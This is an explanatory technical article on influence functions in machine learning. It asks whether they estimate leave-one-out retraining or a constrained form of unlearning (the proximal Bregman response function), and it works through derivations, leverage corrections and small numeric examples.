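# Whether influence functions approximate leave-one-out retraining or constrained unlearning

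## What influence functions compute, and the two questions they may answer

An influence function estimates, without retraining, how a machine-learning model would change if one of its training examples were removed or given less weight. Practitioners use these estimates to debug models, find wrong labels and trace predictions to the training data behind them. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for small regression problems, and it entered machine learning in 2017 as a way to approximate retraining with less computation. Researchers disagree about how good the approximation is for deep networks, partly because "removing an example" can mean two different things.

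Suppose a handwritten-digit classifier classifies a test image of a seven as a one. Its developer finds a similar seven in the training set that was mislabelled as a one. Would the classifier have got the test image right if it had been trained without the mislabelled image?

The obvious way to find out is to delete the image, train again on all the others and show the new classifier the test image. This is called leave-one-out retraining. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) looked for a way to estimate its result without retraining, because checking every image takes one training run per image and their set of digits had 55,000. A retrained deep network may also settle on quite different weights, and may then give different answers on fours and eights unrelated to the deleted image.

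The developer could instead keep the finished classifier and adjust it to fit the mislabelled image less well, while penalising changes to its other predictions and to its weights. This constrained unlearning produces a classifier similar to the original. If the misreading of the test image depended on the mislabelled one, the adjustment should change the prediction for the test image, while predictions for fours and eights stay roughly the same.

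For some simple models, the two procedures lead to nearly the same classifier. For neural networks, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) argued in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that influence functions approximate constrained unlearning much better than they approximate retraining. They named their formal version of constrained unlearning the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) still introduce influence functions in *Under the Influence* as an approximation to leave-one-out retraining, though they add that the standard fixes for neural networks shift the method away from that target.

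### The formula

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers $\theta$ that determine its outputs, so as to make a loss small. The loss $L(z,\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on one example $z$, which consists of an input and its label. For a classifier the loss is large when the model gives the label a low probability. Training on $N$ examples looks for the weights $\theta^\star$ that minimize the average

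$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(z_i,\theta).$$

We can reduce the weight of one example $z$ by minimizing $J(\theta)-\varepsilon L(z,\theta)$ instead of $J(\theta)$. At $\varepsilon=0$, this is the original objective. Since each example has weight $1/N$ in the average, setting $\varepsilon=1/N$ removes $z$ completely and leaves the average loss on the other $N-1$ examples, up to a constant factor that does not change the minimizer.

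An influence function predicts where that minimum goes using only the finished model. It needs two kinds of derivative. The gradient $\nabla L(z,\theta^\star)$ lists how fast the loss on $z$ rises as each weight increases. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss $J$, and it records how sharply that loss curves around $\theta^\star$ in every direction. The estimated change in the loss on a test example is then

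$$\Delta L(z_{\text{test}})\;\approx\;\varepsilon\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta^\star)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^\star),$$

or, in words, the test gradient times the inverse curvature times the training gradient. With $\varepsilon=1/N$ the right-hand side is the influence estimate for removing $z$.

The product is easiest to read from right to left. The training gradient gives the direction in which the weights tend to move when $z$ is removed. The inverse Hessian rescales this movement, making it larger in directions where the average loss is flat, because moving that way barely raises the loss on the other examples, and smaller where the loss is sharply curved. The test gradient converts the movement of the weights into a change in the loss on the test example.

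Leaving out the middle term, the inverse Hessian, can change whether a training example appears helpful or harmful. Koh and Liang showed this with a simple classifier that separates ones from sevens. Without the inverse Hessian, every training seven appeared to help with a test seven. With the full formula, some correctly labelled sevens were identified as harmful because, by the model's measure, they were very unlike the test image.

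Suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$ that summarizes 100 measurements, with loss $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$ on a measurement $x$. The best $\theta$ is the mean. If the mean is 5 and one measurement is 15, the gradient for that measurement is $5-15=-10$ and the Hessian is 1, so the formula predicts that removing it shifts $\theta$ by $-10/100=-0.1$. The exact shift is $-10/99$, or about $-0.101$. For a test value of 4, the test gradient is 1, so the estimated change in test loss is $-0.1$, while the true change is about $-0.096$. The small difference is linearization error, which arises because the estimate is linear and the true response is curved. In this example the mean is the only minimum and any sensible training method finds it, so it doesn't matter which kind of removal the estimate describes.

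The sign of an influence estimate describes the effect of removing a training example. A positive estimate means that the loss on the test example would rise without the training example, so the training example helped. A negative estimate, as for the outlying measurement, means that the training example did harm. Koh and Liang put a minus sign in front of the same product because they differentiate with respect to adding weight to an example, and *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, a review by Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), does the same. In those two papers, a positive score therefore means that the example is harmful. This is only a difference in sign convention, but a reader who overlooks it will read every ranking in reverse.

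### From robust statistics to machine learning

Influence functions began as a way to study estimators, the rules that turn a sample into a number such as a mean. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, used what is essentially the first derivative of an estimator with respect to the data distribution to study how robust the estimator is to small disturbances. For example, a single extreme value can shift the mean by any amount, but it has only a limited effect on a trimmed mean, which discards the extremes. The derivative quantifies this difference.

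In *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression* (1980), R. Dennis Cook and Sanford Weisberg applied the influence function to individual observations, to help analysts find the cases on which a fitted regression depends and decide what to do about them. Their example came from cloud-seeding experiments in Florida. Koh and Liang count 24 observations and ten parameters in it, few enough that one can check the results by refitting the regression. Koh and Liang cite Cook and Weisberg's book *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982) for the formula itself.

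Cook himself was sceptical about extending the influence curve from estimators to single cases. The curve depends on the true distribution behind the data, and Cook (1986) thought that, though valuable for designing robust estimators, it might be "more of a hindrance than a help" in diagnostics that change the weights of cases. His concern about foundations shows that people were asking what the derivative is useful for well before anyone applied it to a deep network.

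Koh and Liang's 2017 contribution was largely a practical way to do the calculation. A model with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which is impractical to store, let alone invert. They avoided building the matrix by approximating the product of its inverse and the test gradient step by step. Each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient, and the same product can be used to compare a test example with all the training examples. Their derivation assumed that the average loss is smooth and strictly convex, which means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. They knew that deep networks violate this assumption and proposed a fix.

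### Damping, the Gauss-Newton matrix and the starting point of retraining

If the loss is shaped like a bowl, it curves upward in every direction at the minimum, so the Hessian has an inverse. A deep network's loss is not shaped like this, and training usually stops before reaching an exact minimum. The loss may be flat in some directions, in which case the inverse does not exist. It may also curve downward in others, and the formula then moves the weights in the wrong direction.

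Damping fixes this by adding a positive constant $\lambda$ to every entry on the diagonal of the matrix, which raises the curvature by $\lambda$ in all directions. This reduces influence much more in directions of low curvature. With $\lambda=0.001$, the inverse of a curvature of 1 falls only to 0.999, while the inverse of a curvature of 0.0001 falls from 10,000 to about 909. Besides making the sum computable, damping therefore suppresses movement in the directions where large movements would barely change the training loss. Mathematically, it amounts to a penalty on moving the weights away from their original values.

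Damping alone has to outweigh the most negative curvature in the Hessian. The Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ removes that difficulty. It treats the network's outputs as if they depended on the weights along straight lines, and keeps only the curvature that comes from the loss as a function of the outputs. For the usual losses, squared error and cross-entropy, this curvature is never negative, so any positive $\lambda$ is enough to make $G+\lambda I$ invertible ($I$ is the matrix with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere). Zhu and Cangelosi recommend the combination for networks whose training stopped short of a minimum. The estimate for removal becomes

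$$\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta)^{\top}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta),$$

with $\theta$ now standing for whatever weights training happened to end on.

Retraining can start from two different places. Cold-start retraining goes back to the original initial weights and runs the whole procedure on the reduced data, while warm-start retraining continues from the finished model's weights with the example removed. On a strongly convex loss, one whose curvature stays above some positive minimum, both reach the same weights if they run long enough. A network with more weights than training examples can have many sets of weights that fit the data equally well, and which one it reaches depends on where training starts. The influence function formula uses only information about the loss near the finished weights, so Bae and colleagues regard the warm start as its more natural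 counterpart. When Koh and Liang tested their estimates on a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, they removed each image and retrained from the finished weights, so their test does not show what cold-start retraining would have given.

### Measuring agreement, and agreement with what

To test an influence function, a researcher estimates the effect of removing each of a number of training examples, then actually removes each one separately and compares the estimated effects with the measured ones. The standard measures of agreement are Pearson and Spearman correlation. Pearson correlation is the covariance of the two lists divided by the product of their standard deviations. It is 1 when the plotted pairs lie on a rising straight line and about 0 when there is no linear relation. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it is 1 whenever both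 lists put the examples in the same order. One extreme example can dominate the Pearson correlation but have little effect on the Spearman correlation, which is why many papers report both. Both stay the same if every estimate is divided by ten, so neither shows whether the estimates are the right size.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests a method on many training examples together. The evaluator draws many random subsets of the training data, trains a model on each and records its output on a test example. The evaluator then adds up the method's scores for the examples in each subset to predict how the outputs will rank. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. Because the LDS is defined using retraining, a poor LDS is evidence that a method predicts retraining poorly, but it doesn't test whether the method approximates constrained unlearning.

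All these measures presuppose a counterfactual target, the exact quantity that the estimate is meant to approximate. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines the target by the change to the data (removal, say, or a slight reduction in weight), the training procedure that follows, and the behaviour under study. The choice of behaviour matters because the loss on a test image and the margin between its two likeliest labels can be most influenced by different training examples. The paper pairs influence functions with an infinitesimal change of weight followed by local re-optimization, meaning that the model settles into the nearest new optimum. It pairs leave-one-out with removal followed by retraining.

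In the example of the misread seven, suppose, with invented numbers, that retraining without the mislabelled image would lower the loss on the test image by 0.30, that constrained unlearning would lower it by 0.05, and that the influence estimate is $-0.05$. The estimate matches the effect of constrained unlearning exactly but misses five sixths of the effect of retraining. Inverting the matrix more precisely would not help, because the inversion does not cause the gap. Li and colleagues call this specification mismatch, and use the term approximation error for a method's failure to match the quantity it is meant to estimate. Better numerical methods can reduce only approximation error. The two can occur together, and a low correlation with retraining is not enough to distinguish them.

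The danger in this defence is that, given enough freedom in choosing the target, almost any score can be called accurate about something. Li and colleagues show that plain similarity between the features of two examples equals an exact influence, up to a constant factor, if the counterfactual is a single small update on a loss constructed for the purpose. A close match with constrained unlearning therefore supports influence functions only for people who have a use for constrained unlearning. A developer who wants to know which training images the present classifier relies on when it misreads the seven may well be one of them. For a developer who plans to delete the image and train the next version from scratch, the relevant figure is the 0.30.

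## Theory: when the formula predicts retraining

The influence function formula gives the exact rate at which a model's optimal parameters begin to change as one training example is down-weighted. For it to predict retraining without that example, the parameters must keep changing at about that rate until the example's weight reaches zero, and retraining must end at the minimum this path leads to. Linear and logistic regression usually meet the second condition, and they meet the first when there are many more examples than parameters.

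### Deriving the formula

The derivation, which Bae and colleagues give in full, starts from the response function. This is the set of weights that minimizes the training loss minus $\varepsilon$ times the loss on the example $z$:

$$r(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_{\theta}\;J(\theta)-\varepsilon L(z,\theta).$$

It runs from the finished model $\theta^\star$ at $\varepsilon=0$ to the weights that leave-one-out retraining looks for at $\varepsilon=1/N$. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every $\varepsilon$

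$$\nabla J(r(\varepsilon))-\varepsilon\nabla L(z,r(\varepsilon))=0.$$

For most models nobody can solve this equation for $r(\varepsilon)$, but the implicit function theorem gives the slope of $r$ without a solution. The theorem applies if the loss has continuous second derivatives and the Hessian $H$ at $\theta^\star$ is invertible. It then guarantees that, for $\varepsilon$ near zero, the solutions near $\theta^\star$ form a single smooth curve. Differentiating the equation along that curve gives

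$$\left[\nabla^2 J(r(\varepsilon))-\varepsilon\nabla^2 L(z,r(\varepsilon))\right]r'(\varepsilon)=\nabla L(z,r(\varepsilon)).$$

At $\varepsilon=0$ the matrix in brackets is simply $H$, and so

$$r'(0)=H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^\star).$$

Nothing up to this point is approximate. The approximation begins when we follow the tangent from $\varepsilon=0$ all the way to $\varepsilon=1/N$:

$$r(1/N)\;\approx\;\theta^\star+\frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^\star).$$

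The test gradient then converts this shift into an estimated change in test loss. This is a second linear approximation, because the test loss is also nonlinear in the weights.

The derivation first requires full convergence, since $\theta^\star$ lies on the curve only if the gradient of $J$ is zero there. If training stopped early, continuing to the minimum would move the weights even without removing an example. Solving for $r'(0)$ then requires an invertible Hessian. Without one, the equation has either no solution or infinitely many.

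The theorem describes one curve near $\theta^\star$ and does not rule out other minima, where retraining from the initial weights might end. Strong convexity rules them out by guaranteeing a unique minimum. Bae and colleagues add that if the loss on every example is strongly convex, the reduced objective is guaranteed to stay strongly convex only up to $\varepsilon=1/N$, the value at which $z$ is completely removed. Beyond that value, $z$ has negative weight, so fitting it badly lowers the objective.

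The change in $\varepsilon$ also has to be small enough for the tangent to stay close to the curve. The slope varies because removing $z$ also removes its contribution to the loss's curvature, and because the gradients change as the weights move. Removing one example in 50,000 changes $\varepsilon$ by only 0.00002, but even that can be too much if the weights depend strongly on that example.

### An example with five numbers

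Suppose the data are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the model is a single number $\theta$, and the loss on a measurement $x$ is $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$. The optimum is the mean, 4. The gradient for the measurement 10 is $4-10=-6$ and the Hessian of the mean loss is 1, so the estimated shift from removing that measurement is $-6/5=-1.2$. The mean of the other four numbers is 2.5, so the true shift is $-1.5$. The estimate has the right sign but is 20% too small.

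In this case the response function is $r(\varepsilon)=4-6\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, and the influence function replaces it with the line $4-6\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0.02$, a tenth of the way to removal, the curve is at 3.878 and the line is at 3.880. At $\varepsilon=0.2$, where the measurement has zero weight, the curve is at 2.5 and the line is at 2.8.

Taking a Newton step on the total loss of the four remaining numbers removes the error. The step fits a parabola to the loss at the current point and moves to the parabola's minimum. The gradient at 4 is $3+2+1+0=6$ and the curvature is 4, one unit from each number, so the step is $-6/4=-1.5$. The influence estimate divides the same $-6$ by 5, the curvature before the removal. One Newton step is exact for any loss that is quadratic in the weights, because the parabola then matches the loss everywhere.

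The estimated change in a test loss can be wrong even if the shift in the weights is exact. If the test value is 4, the model predicts it perfectly, so the test gradient and the influence estimate are both zero, but the true loss rises from 0 to $\tfrac12(2.5-4)^2=1.125$. Evaluating the test loss at the new weights removes this error, though the influence function's shift of $-1.2$ would still give a loss of 0.72, which is too low.

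### Leverage

The two estimated shifts differ by a factor of $1.5/1.2=1.25$, which equals $1/(1-\tfrac15)$. The $\tfrac15$ is the share of the total curvature that came from the removed measurement. Its generalization to linear regression with many weights is the example's leverage,

$$h_i=x_i^{\top}\Big(\sum_j x_jx_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the list of input features of example $i$. Leverage lies between 0 and 1. It is high when few other examples help to determine the weights in the direction of $x_i$. With squared error, the exact shift after removing example $i$ is the influence estimate divided by $1-h_i$. An estimate for an example with leverage 0.01 therefore gives 99% of the true shift. At a leverage of 0.5 it gives half, and at 0.99 it gives one hundredth.

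In a linear regression without regularization (a penalty on large weights), the leverages of all the examples add up to the number of weights, so with $d$ weights and $N$ examples the average leverage is $d/N$. Influence functions should therefore work well for a regression with ten weights and ten thousand examples, and badly for one with nearly as many weights as examples. A larger dataset does not lower the average leverage if the number of weights grows in proportion.

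Logistic regression, the standard linear model for classification, has no exact correction of this kind because its curvature changes with the weights. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) derived the size of the errors in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, assuming that the features follow a normal distribution and that both $d$ and the number of removed examples are far below $\sqrt N$. For one randomly chosen example, the error of the Newton step is of order $d/N^2$, and the gap between the influence estimate and the Newton step is of order $d^{3/2}/N^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Removing the example moves the weights by about $\sqrt d/N$, so the relative error is about $d/N$ for the influence estimate, which is again the average leverage, and about $\sqrt d/N$ for the Newton step. With 100 weights and a million examples, both relative errors are negligible.

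Rubinstein and Hopkins's proof also needs weaker assumptions than earlier proofs, which required the loss to curve upward by some minimum amount everywhere. Unregularized logistic regression violates that requirement because its curvature shrinks towards zero as the weights grow. Regularization formally satisfies it, but the penalties that work well in practice are so small that the resulting error bound grows with the size of the dataset. Rubinstein and Hopkins need the loss on the remaining data to be strongly convex only near the point that the Newton step reaches, and its curvature to change slowly along the step. If the loss is convex everywhere, the step then ends close to the retrained model. Otherwise, their theorem guarantees only that some local minimum lies nearby, and retraining may end at a different one.

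Classical influence estimates can fail when a model has more weights than training examples, even if the loss is convex. *Newfluence* (2025) fitted a regularized logistic regression with 1,000 weights to 500 simulated examples and compared the estimated and true effects of removing each example on the loss for 100 test points. The classical estimates were inaccurate. A correction designed for models with many weights came much closer and took a similar amount of computation. Because the loss had only one minimum, the error did not come from retraining to a different solution. Bae and colleagues found that influence estimates closely matched leave-one-out retraining in regularized logistic regressions on two small medical datasets, where examples outnumbered weights.

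### Removing groups of examples

A developer may want to know the effect of removing many examples at once, such as everything from one source. Influence estimates for a test prediction or test loss are additive, so the estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested these sums on regularized logistic regression. For each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data, and retrained without each group. Some groups were random. To make the approximation as inaccurate as possible, they built others from examples likely to act together, such as those with similar features or with large influence on the same test example.

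The estimates ranked the groups well, with Spearman correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between the estimated and actual effects on test predictions, test losses and the loss on the removed examples. But the estimates were often far off in size. They were usually too small, though not consistently so for groups whose removal was predicted to lower the test loss. A Newton step that used the curvature after removing the whole group was much more accurate on most of the datasets.

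Koh and colleagues also looked at groups that arise naturally. In a dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, the correlation between the estimated and actual effects of removing one worker's examples was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of the text. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict that worker's influence. A ranking of this quality is useful for deciding which sources to examine first, even if every estimated effect is too small.

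The reason for the underestimates is clearest when the group consists of $m$ copies of one example. Koh and colleagues proved that, for a test prediction, the Newton step then equals the influence estimate divided by $1-mh$, where $h$ is the leverage of one copy. Suppose the training set contains ten copies of the mislabelled seven, each with a leverage of 0.09. Removing one has little effect because the other nine still constrain the weights, and the influence estimate is 91% of the Newton step. Removing all ten leaves almost nothing to determine the weights in that direction, so the summed estimate is only a tenth of the Newton step.

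Influence estimates are also not guaranteed to rank groups correctly. If one group has a correction factor of 10 and another has a factor of 1.1, the group with the larger estimate can have the smaller effect. When the examples in a group differ from one another, removing them can also move the weights in a different direction from the one estimated, as well as a different distance. Koh and colleagues constructed groups in synthetic data for which the influence estimate and the Newton step had opposite signs. They left open why the estimates work so much better on real datasets.

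A separate Newton step for every group takes a lot of computation, since each group requires a new matrix inverse. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, proposed computing a Newton step for each single example and adding up the steps. For linear and logistic regression this only requires dividing each influence estimate by $1-h_i$, with a version of leverage for logistic regression that also depends on the predicted probability $p_i$:

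$$h_i=p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i^{\top}H_{\text{total}}^{-1}x_i,$$

where $H_{\text{total}}$ is the Hessian of the summed loss. Suppose two examples have influence estimates of $-0.2$ and $-0.3$ for some prediction, and leverages of 0.2 and 0.5. Their plain sum is $-0.5$. After rescaling, the estimates are $-0.25$ and $-0.6$, which add up to $-0.85$.

The experiments compared ordinary and rescaled influence estimates on logistic regressions that classified images, e-mails and sound clips, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. The models were large relative to their data. One had 2,048 features and 1,800 training images of dogs and fish, and another had 3,294 features and 4,137 e-mails. The rescaled estimates were close to the retraining results in nearly every case, while the ordinary ones were typically too small. The two methods agreed when examples far outnumbered features, or when strong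 regularization kept the leverages low. On a dataset of cats and dogs, the ordinary estimates also ranked the removed groups incorrectly, because the correction factors depended on how the groups were chosen.

This partly answers the question that Koh and colleagues left open. If most examples have similar leverage, the correction multiplies all the estimates by about the same factor, which is always greater than 1. The uncorrected estimates are then all too small, but their ranking stays the same. Rubinstein and Hopkins also tried a case much like the misread seven. They added a test image to the training set with the wrong label and estimated how the model's output for that image would change if it were removed from the training set. The rescaled estimates were much closer to the results of retraining.

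Rescaling each example separately still ignores overlap between the members of a group. For example, if 100 measurements have a mean of 5 and ten of them are 15, removing those ten shifts the mean by $-1.111$. The influence estimates add up to $-1$ and the rescaled ones to only $-1.010$, because each measurement alone has a leverage of 0.01. In their paper on Newton steps, Rubinstein and Hopkins therefore multiply the rescaled sum by $N/(N-k)$ for a group of $k$ examples, which gives $-1.122$ here. In their tests on random groups from a synthetic dataset and a set of film reviews, this second correction made the sum about as accurate as a full Newton step. It would do little for ten copies of an example in a large dataset, even if each had a leverage of 0.09, because $N/(N-k)$ depends only on how many examples are removed, not on what they have in common.

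### When the model fits its data exactly

Leverage reaches 1 when the other examples leave the weights undetermined in some direction, which is common in models with at least as many weights as training examples. A model with two weights is enough to show the consequences. Suppose it predicts $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$ and is trained with squared error by gradient descent from $(0,0)$. The first training point is $x=(1,0)$ with target 1, and the second is $x=(1,1)$ with target 2. Only the weights $(1,1)$ fit both points, and training converges to them.

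Removing the second point leaves only the requirement that $\theta_1=1$, so every pair $(1,\theta_2)$ fits perfectly. Cold-start retraining goes from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$, because the gradient of the remaining loss has no $\theta_2$ component. Warm-start retraining begins at $(1,1)$, where the remaining loss is already zero, and stays there. Both results follow from the fact that gradient descent on a quadratic loss converges to the minimum nearest its starting point. Bae and colleagues use this property to explain the difference between the two starts.

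The influence estimate is zero because the finished model fits the second point exactly. The gradient for that point is therefore zero, and so is its product with the inverse Hessian. For the input $(1,1)$, the original and warm-start models both predict 2, while the cold-start model predicts 1, so the estimate matches warm-start retraining but not cold-start retraining. Similarly, a network that has memorized the mislabelled seven has a gradient close to zero for that image, however much cold-start retraining without the image would change the predictions.

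The usual checks on the finished model would not have revealed the problem, because training converged, the minimum was unique and the Hessian was invertible. The estimate is exact for any partial reduction in the second point's weight. With 99% of that weight gone, the point still determines $\theta_2$, and the minimum remains at $(1,1)$. The minimum stops being unique only when the point is removed completely. A Newton step cannot fix the estimate, because the Hessian after removal has no inverse and the correction $1/(1-h)$ would require dividing zero by zero. The error bound in *Rescaled Influence Functions* excludes such cases by assuming that every example's leverage stays below 1 by some margin.

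Regularization makes the minimum unique again, but the estimate may remain poor. Suppose training adds the small penalty $0.005(\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2)$ to the total loss, the sum of $\tfrac12(\text{error})^2$ over the points. The minimum is then about $(1.000,\,0.990)$ with both points and $(0.990,\,0)$ without the second, and retraining reaches the same weights from either start. Removing the second point lowers $\theta_2$ by 0.990, but the influence formula estimates a drop of 0.0097, about a hundred times too small. The second point has a leverage $h$ of about 0.9902, and dividing the estimate by $1-h$ recovers the full 0.990. This penalty pulls the weights towards zero, where training began. Damping, which pulls them towards the finished weights, would leave $\theta_2$ at 1 in the original example.

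## Theory: the formula as constrained unlearning

In practice, influence estimates for deep networks use the damped Gauss-Newton matrix and the weights where training stopped. The derivation in the previous section does not cover this case because it requires the true Hessian and a minimum of the training loss. Bae and colleagues looked for an objective whose minimum moves at the rate the practical formula gives, and found the PBRF, their formal version of constrained unlearning. Its construction deals with damping first, then unfinished training, and then the example to be unlearned.

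### Damping as a penalty on distance

Suppose for now that training did reach a minimum $\theta^\star$. Take the objective with example $z$ down-weighted by $\varepsilon$ and add a penalty on the squared distance from $\theta^\star$:

$$J(\theta)-\varepsilon L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^\star\|^2.$$

At $\theta^\star$ the penalty and its gradient are both zero, so $\theta^\star$ remains a minimum when $\varepsilon=0$. The penalty's second derivative is $\lambda$ in every direction, which adds $\lambda I$ to the Hessian. Repeating the derivation from the previous section then gives the slope

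$$(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^\star),$$

which is the influence formula with damping. Someone who adds damping just to make the matrix invertible has therefore also changed the counterfactual target. It is now warm-start retraining with a charge for leaving the finished weights.

In the previous section's example, the model is a single number fit to the data 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. Training has converged to the mean of 4, and retraining without the 10 shifts it by $-1.5$. With a damping of 0.25, the penalized objective has its minimum at a shift of $-1.143$, and the damped influence estimate is $-6/(5\times1.25)=-0.96$. The estimate falls short of retraining by 0.54, of which 0.357 comes from the penalty and 0.183 from linearization error.

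Bae and colleagues also link the penalized objective to early stopping. On a quadratic loss, stopping gradient descent early has much the same effect as penalizing distance from the starting point, because the weights move quickly in sharply curved directions and slowly in flat ones. The penalized objective therefore resembles warm-start retraining for a limited number of steps.

### Replacing the loss of an unfinished model

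A penalty on distance is not enough when training stopped before reaching a minimum. Suppose that training on the five numbers stopped at 3, on its way up to 4. If the penalty is centred on 3, the damping stays at 0.25 and $\varepsilon=0$, so that no example loses any weight, then the minimum of the objective is at 3.8. The model moves by 0.8 even though no example was removed, because further training would still reduce the original loss.

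Bae and colleagues regard this movement as a nuisance when measuring the effect of one example. They illustrate it with a partly trained classifier and a training point in one corner of the plane. Retraining without the point shifts the whole boundary between the classes, mostly to fit the other points better, while the influence estimate changes the boundary only near the removed point.

Their remedy is to replace the training loss with a function that the current weights $\theta^s$ already minimize, whether or not training has converged. Write $f(\theta,x_i)$ for the model's outputs on input $x_i$, and $\ell_i(y)$ for the loss on example $i$ as a function of those outputs. The Bregman divergence between new outputs $y$ and current outputs $y^s$ is

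$$D_i(y,y^s)=\ell_i(y)-\ell_i(y^s)-\nabla \ell_i(y^s)^{\top}(y-y^s).$$

The last two terms describe the tangent to the loss at the current outputs, so the divergence is the amount by which the loss at $y$ exceeds that tangent (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The usual losses are convex in the outputs, and a convex function never falls below its tangent, so the divergence is never negative. It is zero when the outputs have not changed.

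For squared error, $\ell_i(y)=\tfrac12(y-t_i)^2$ with target $t_i$, and the algebra reduces to

$$D_i(y,y^s)=\tfrac12(y-y^s)^2.$$

The current prediction has replaced the target, so the average divergence over the training set is the training error on a dataset in which every target equals the model's current prediction.

Cross-entropy works in a similar way if the outputs are logits, the scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. If $p^s$ are the current probabilities and $p$ the new ones, the divergence is

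$$D_i(y,y^s)=\sum_k p^s_k\log\frac{p^s_k}{p_k},$$

the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Up to a constant, it is the cross-entropy loss with the label replaced by the model's current probabilities, which Bae and colleagues call soft targets.

Suppose the classifier gives an image labelled as a seven a probability of 0.3 for seven and 0.7 for one. If an adjustment raises the probability of seven to 0.4, the ordinary loss on the image falls from 1.20 to 0.92. The divergence rises from 0 to 0.02, because it is at its minimum at the original probabilities and any change increases it, even one towards the right answer. The labels drop out of both losses because they enter only through terms that are constant or linear in the outputs, and subtracting the tangent cancels all such terms.

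### The full objective

The last step is to subtract the loss on the example $z$ with weight $\varepsilon$. The PBRF is the set of weights that minimizes the result:

$$r_{\text{PBRF}}(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),f(\theta^s,x_i)\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2-\varepsilon L(z,\theta).$$

The divergences penalize changes in the model's predictions on the training inputs, and the squared distance penalizes changes in its weights. Subtracting the loss on $z$ favors weights that fit $z$ less well. At $\varepsilon=0$ only the two penalties remain. Both are zero at $\theta^s$, and the distance penalty is positive everywhere else, so $\theta^s$ is the unique minimum. As before, $\varepsilon=1/N$ corresponds to removing $z$.

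*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) adds the loss on the example instead of subtracting it. This version describes a language model that learns an extra sequence while staying close to its current predictions and weights.

The sum of divergences includes $z$ itself, which limits how far the unlearning goes. At $\varepsilon=1/N$, the loss on $z$ appears once with a plus sign, inside the divergence, and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. What remains of $z$, apart from a constant, is

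$$-\frac1N\nabla \ell_z(y^s)^{\top}(y-y^s),$$

where $y$ and $y^s$ are now the outputs on $z$. This is a steady push on those outputs in the direction that raises the loss, and its strength depends only on how badly the model fits $z$ at present. If the misread-seven classifier gives the mislabelled image a probability of 0.999 for the wrong label, the push on that label's logit has size $0.001/N$, and the weights barely move.

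With squared error and a perfect fit, there is no push, and the PBRF stays at $\theta^s$ for any network. Constrained unlearning of the second point would leave the two-weight model from the previous section unchanged, as its influence estimate of zero predicts. "Unlearning" therefore means something narrower here than in ordinary speech. It removes the example's pull on the current weights but can leave in place what the model learned from the example earlier.

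If a model's outputs are linear in its weights and it was trained to convergence without regularization, the tangents in the divergences add up to a constant. The average divergence then equals the training loss up to that constant, so the PBRF differs from retraining only through the damping penalty. Constrained unlearning and retraining are therefore hard to tell apart in linear and logistic regression trained to convergence.

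### Why the formula is exact at $\varepsilon=0$

Bae and colleagues showed that the influence formula is the first-order approximation to the PBRF for linear models. Grosse and colleagues stated the derivative for networks in general, and Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) wrote out the proof for any smooth network in *Groups Don't Move as One*. The proof depends on one cancellation in the second derivatives.

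Let $J_i$ be the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs on $x_i$ with respect to the weights. Differentiating the divergence with respect to the outputs gives

$$e_i(\theta)=\nabla \ell_i\big(f(\theta,x_i)\big)-\nabla \ell_i\big(f(\theta^s,x_i)\big),$$

the difference between the loss gradient at the new outputs and at the current ones. By the chain rule, the gradient of the divergence with respect to the weights is $J_i^\top e_i$. Differentiating once more produces two terms:

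$$\nabla^2_\theta D_i=J_i^{\top}H_iJ_i+\sum_a e_{i,a}\,\nabla^2_\theta f_a(\theta,x_i).$$

Here $H_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, and $a$ runs over the individual outputs. The network's own curvature appears only in the sum, multiplied by $e_i$. At the current weights $e_i$ is zero by construction, so the sum vanishes. Averaging what is left over the training set gives

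$$G=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N J_i^{\top}H_iJ_i,$$

which is the Gauss-Newton matrix.

For the ordinary training loss, the same calculation has $\nabla \ell_i(f(\theta,x_i))$ in place of $e_i$. This gradient is zero only for examples that the model fits perfectly, so in general $G$ only approximates the Hessian of the training loss, whereas $G$ is the exact Hessian of the divergence term at $\theta^s$.

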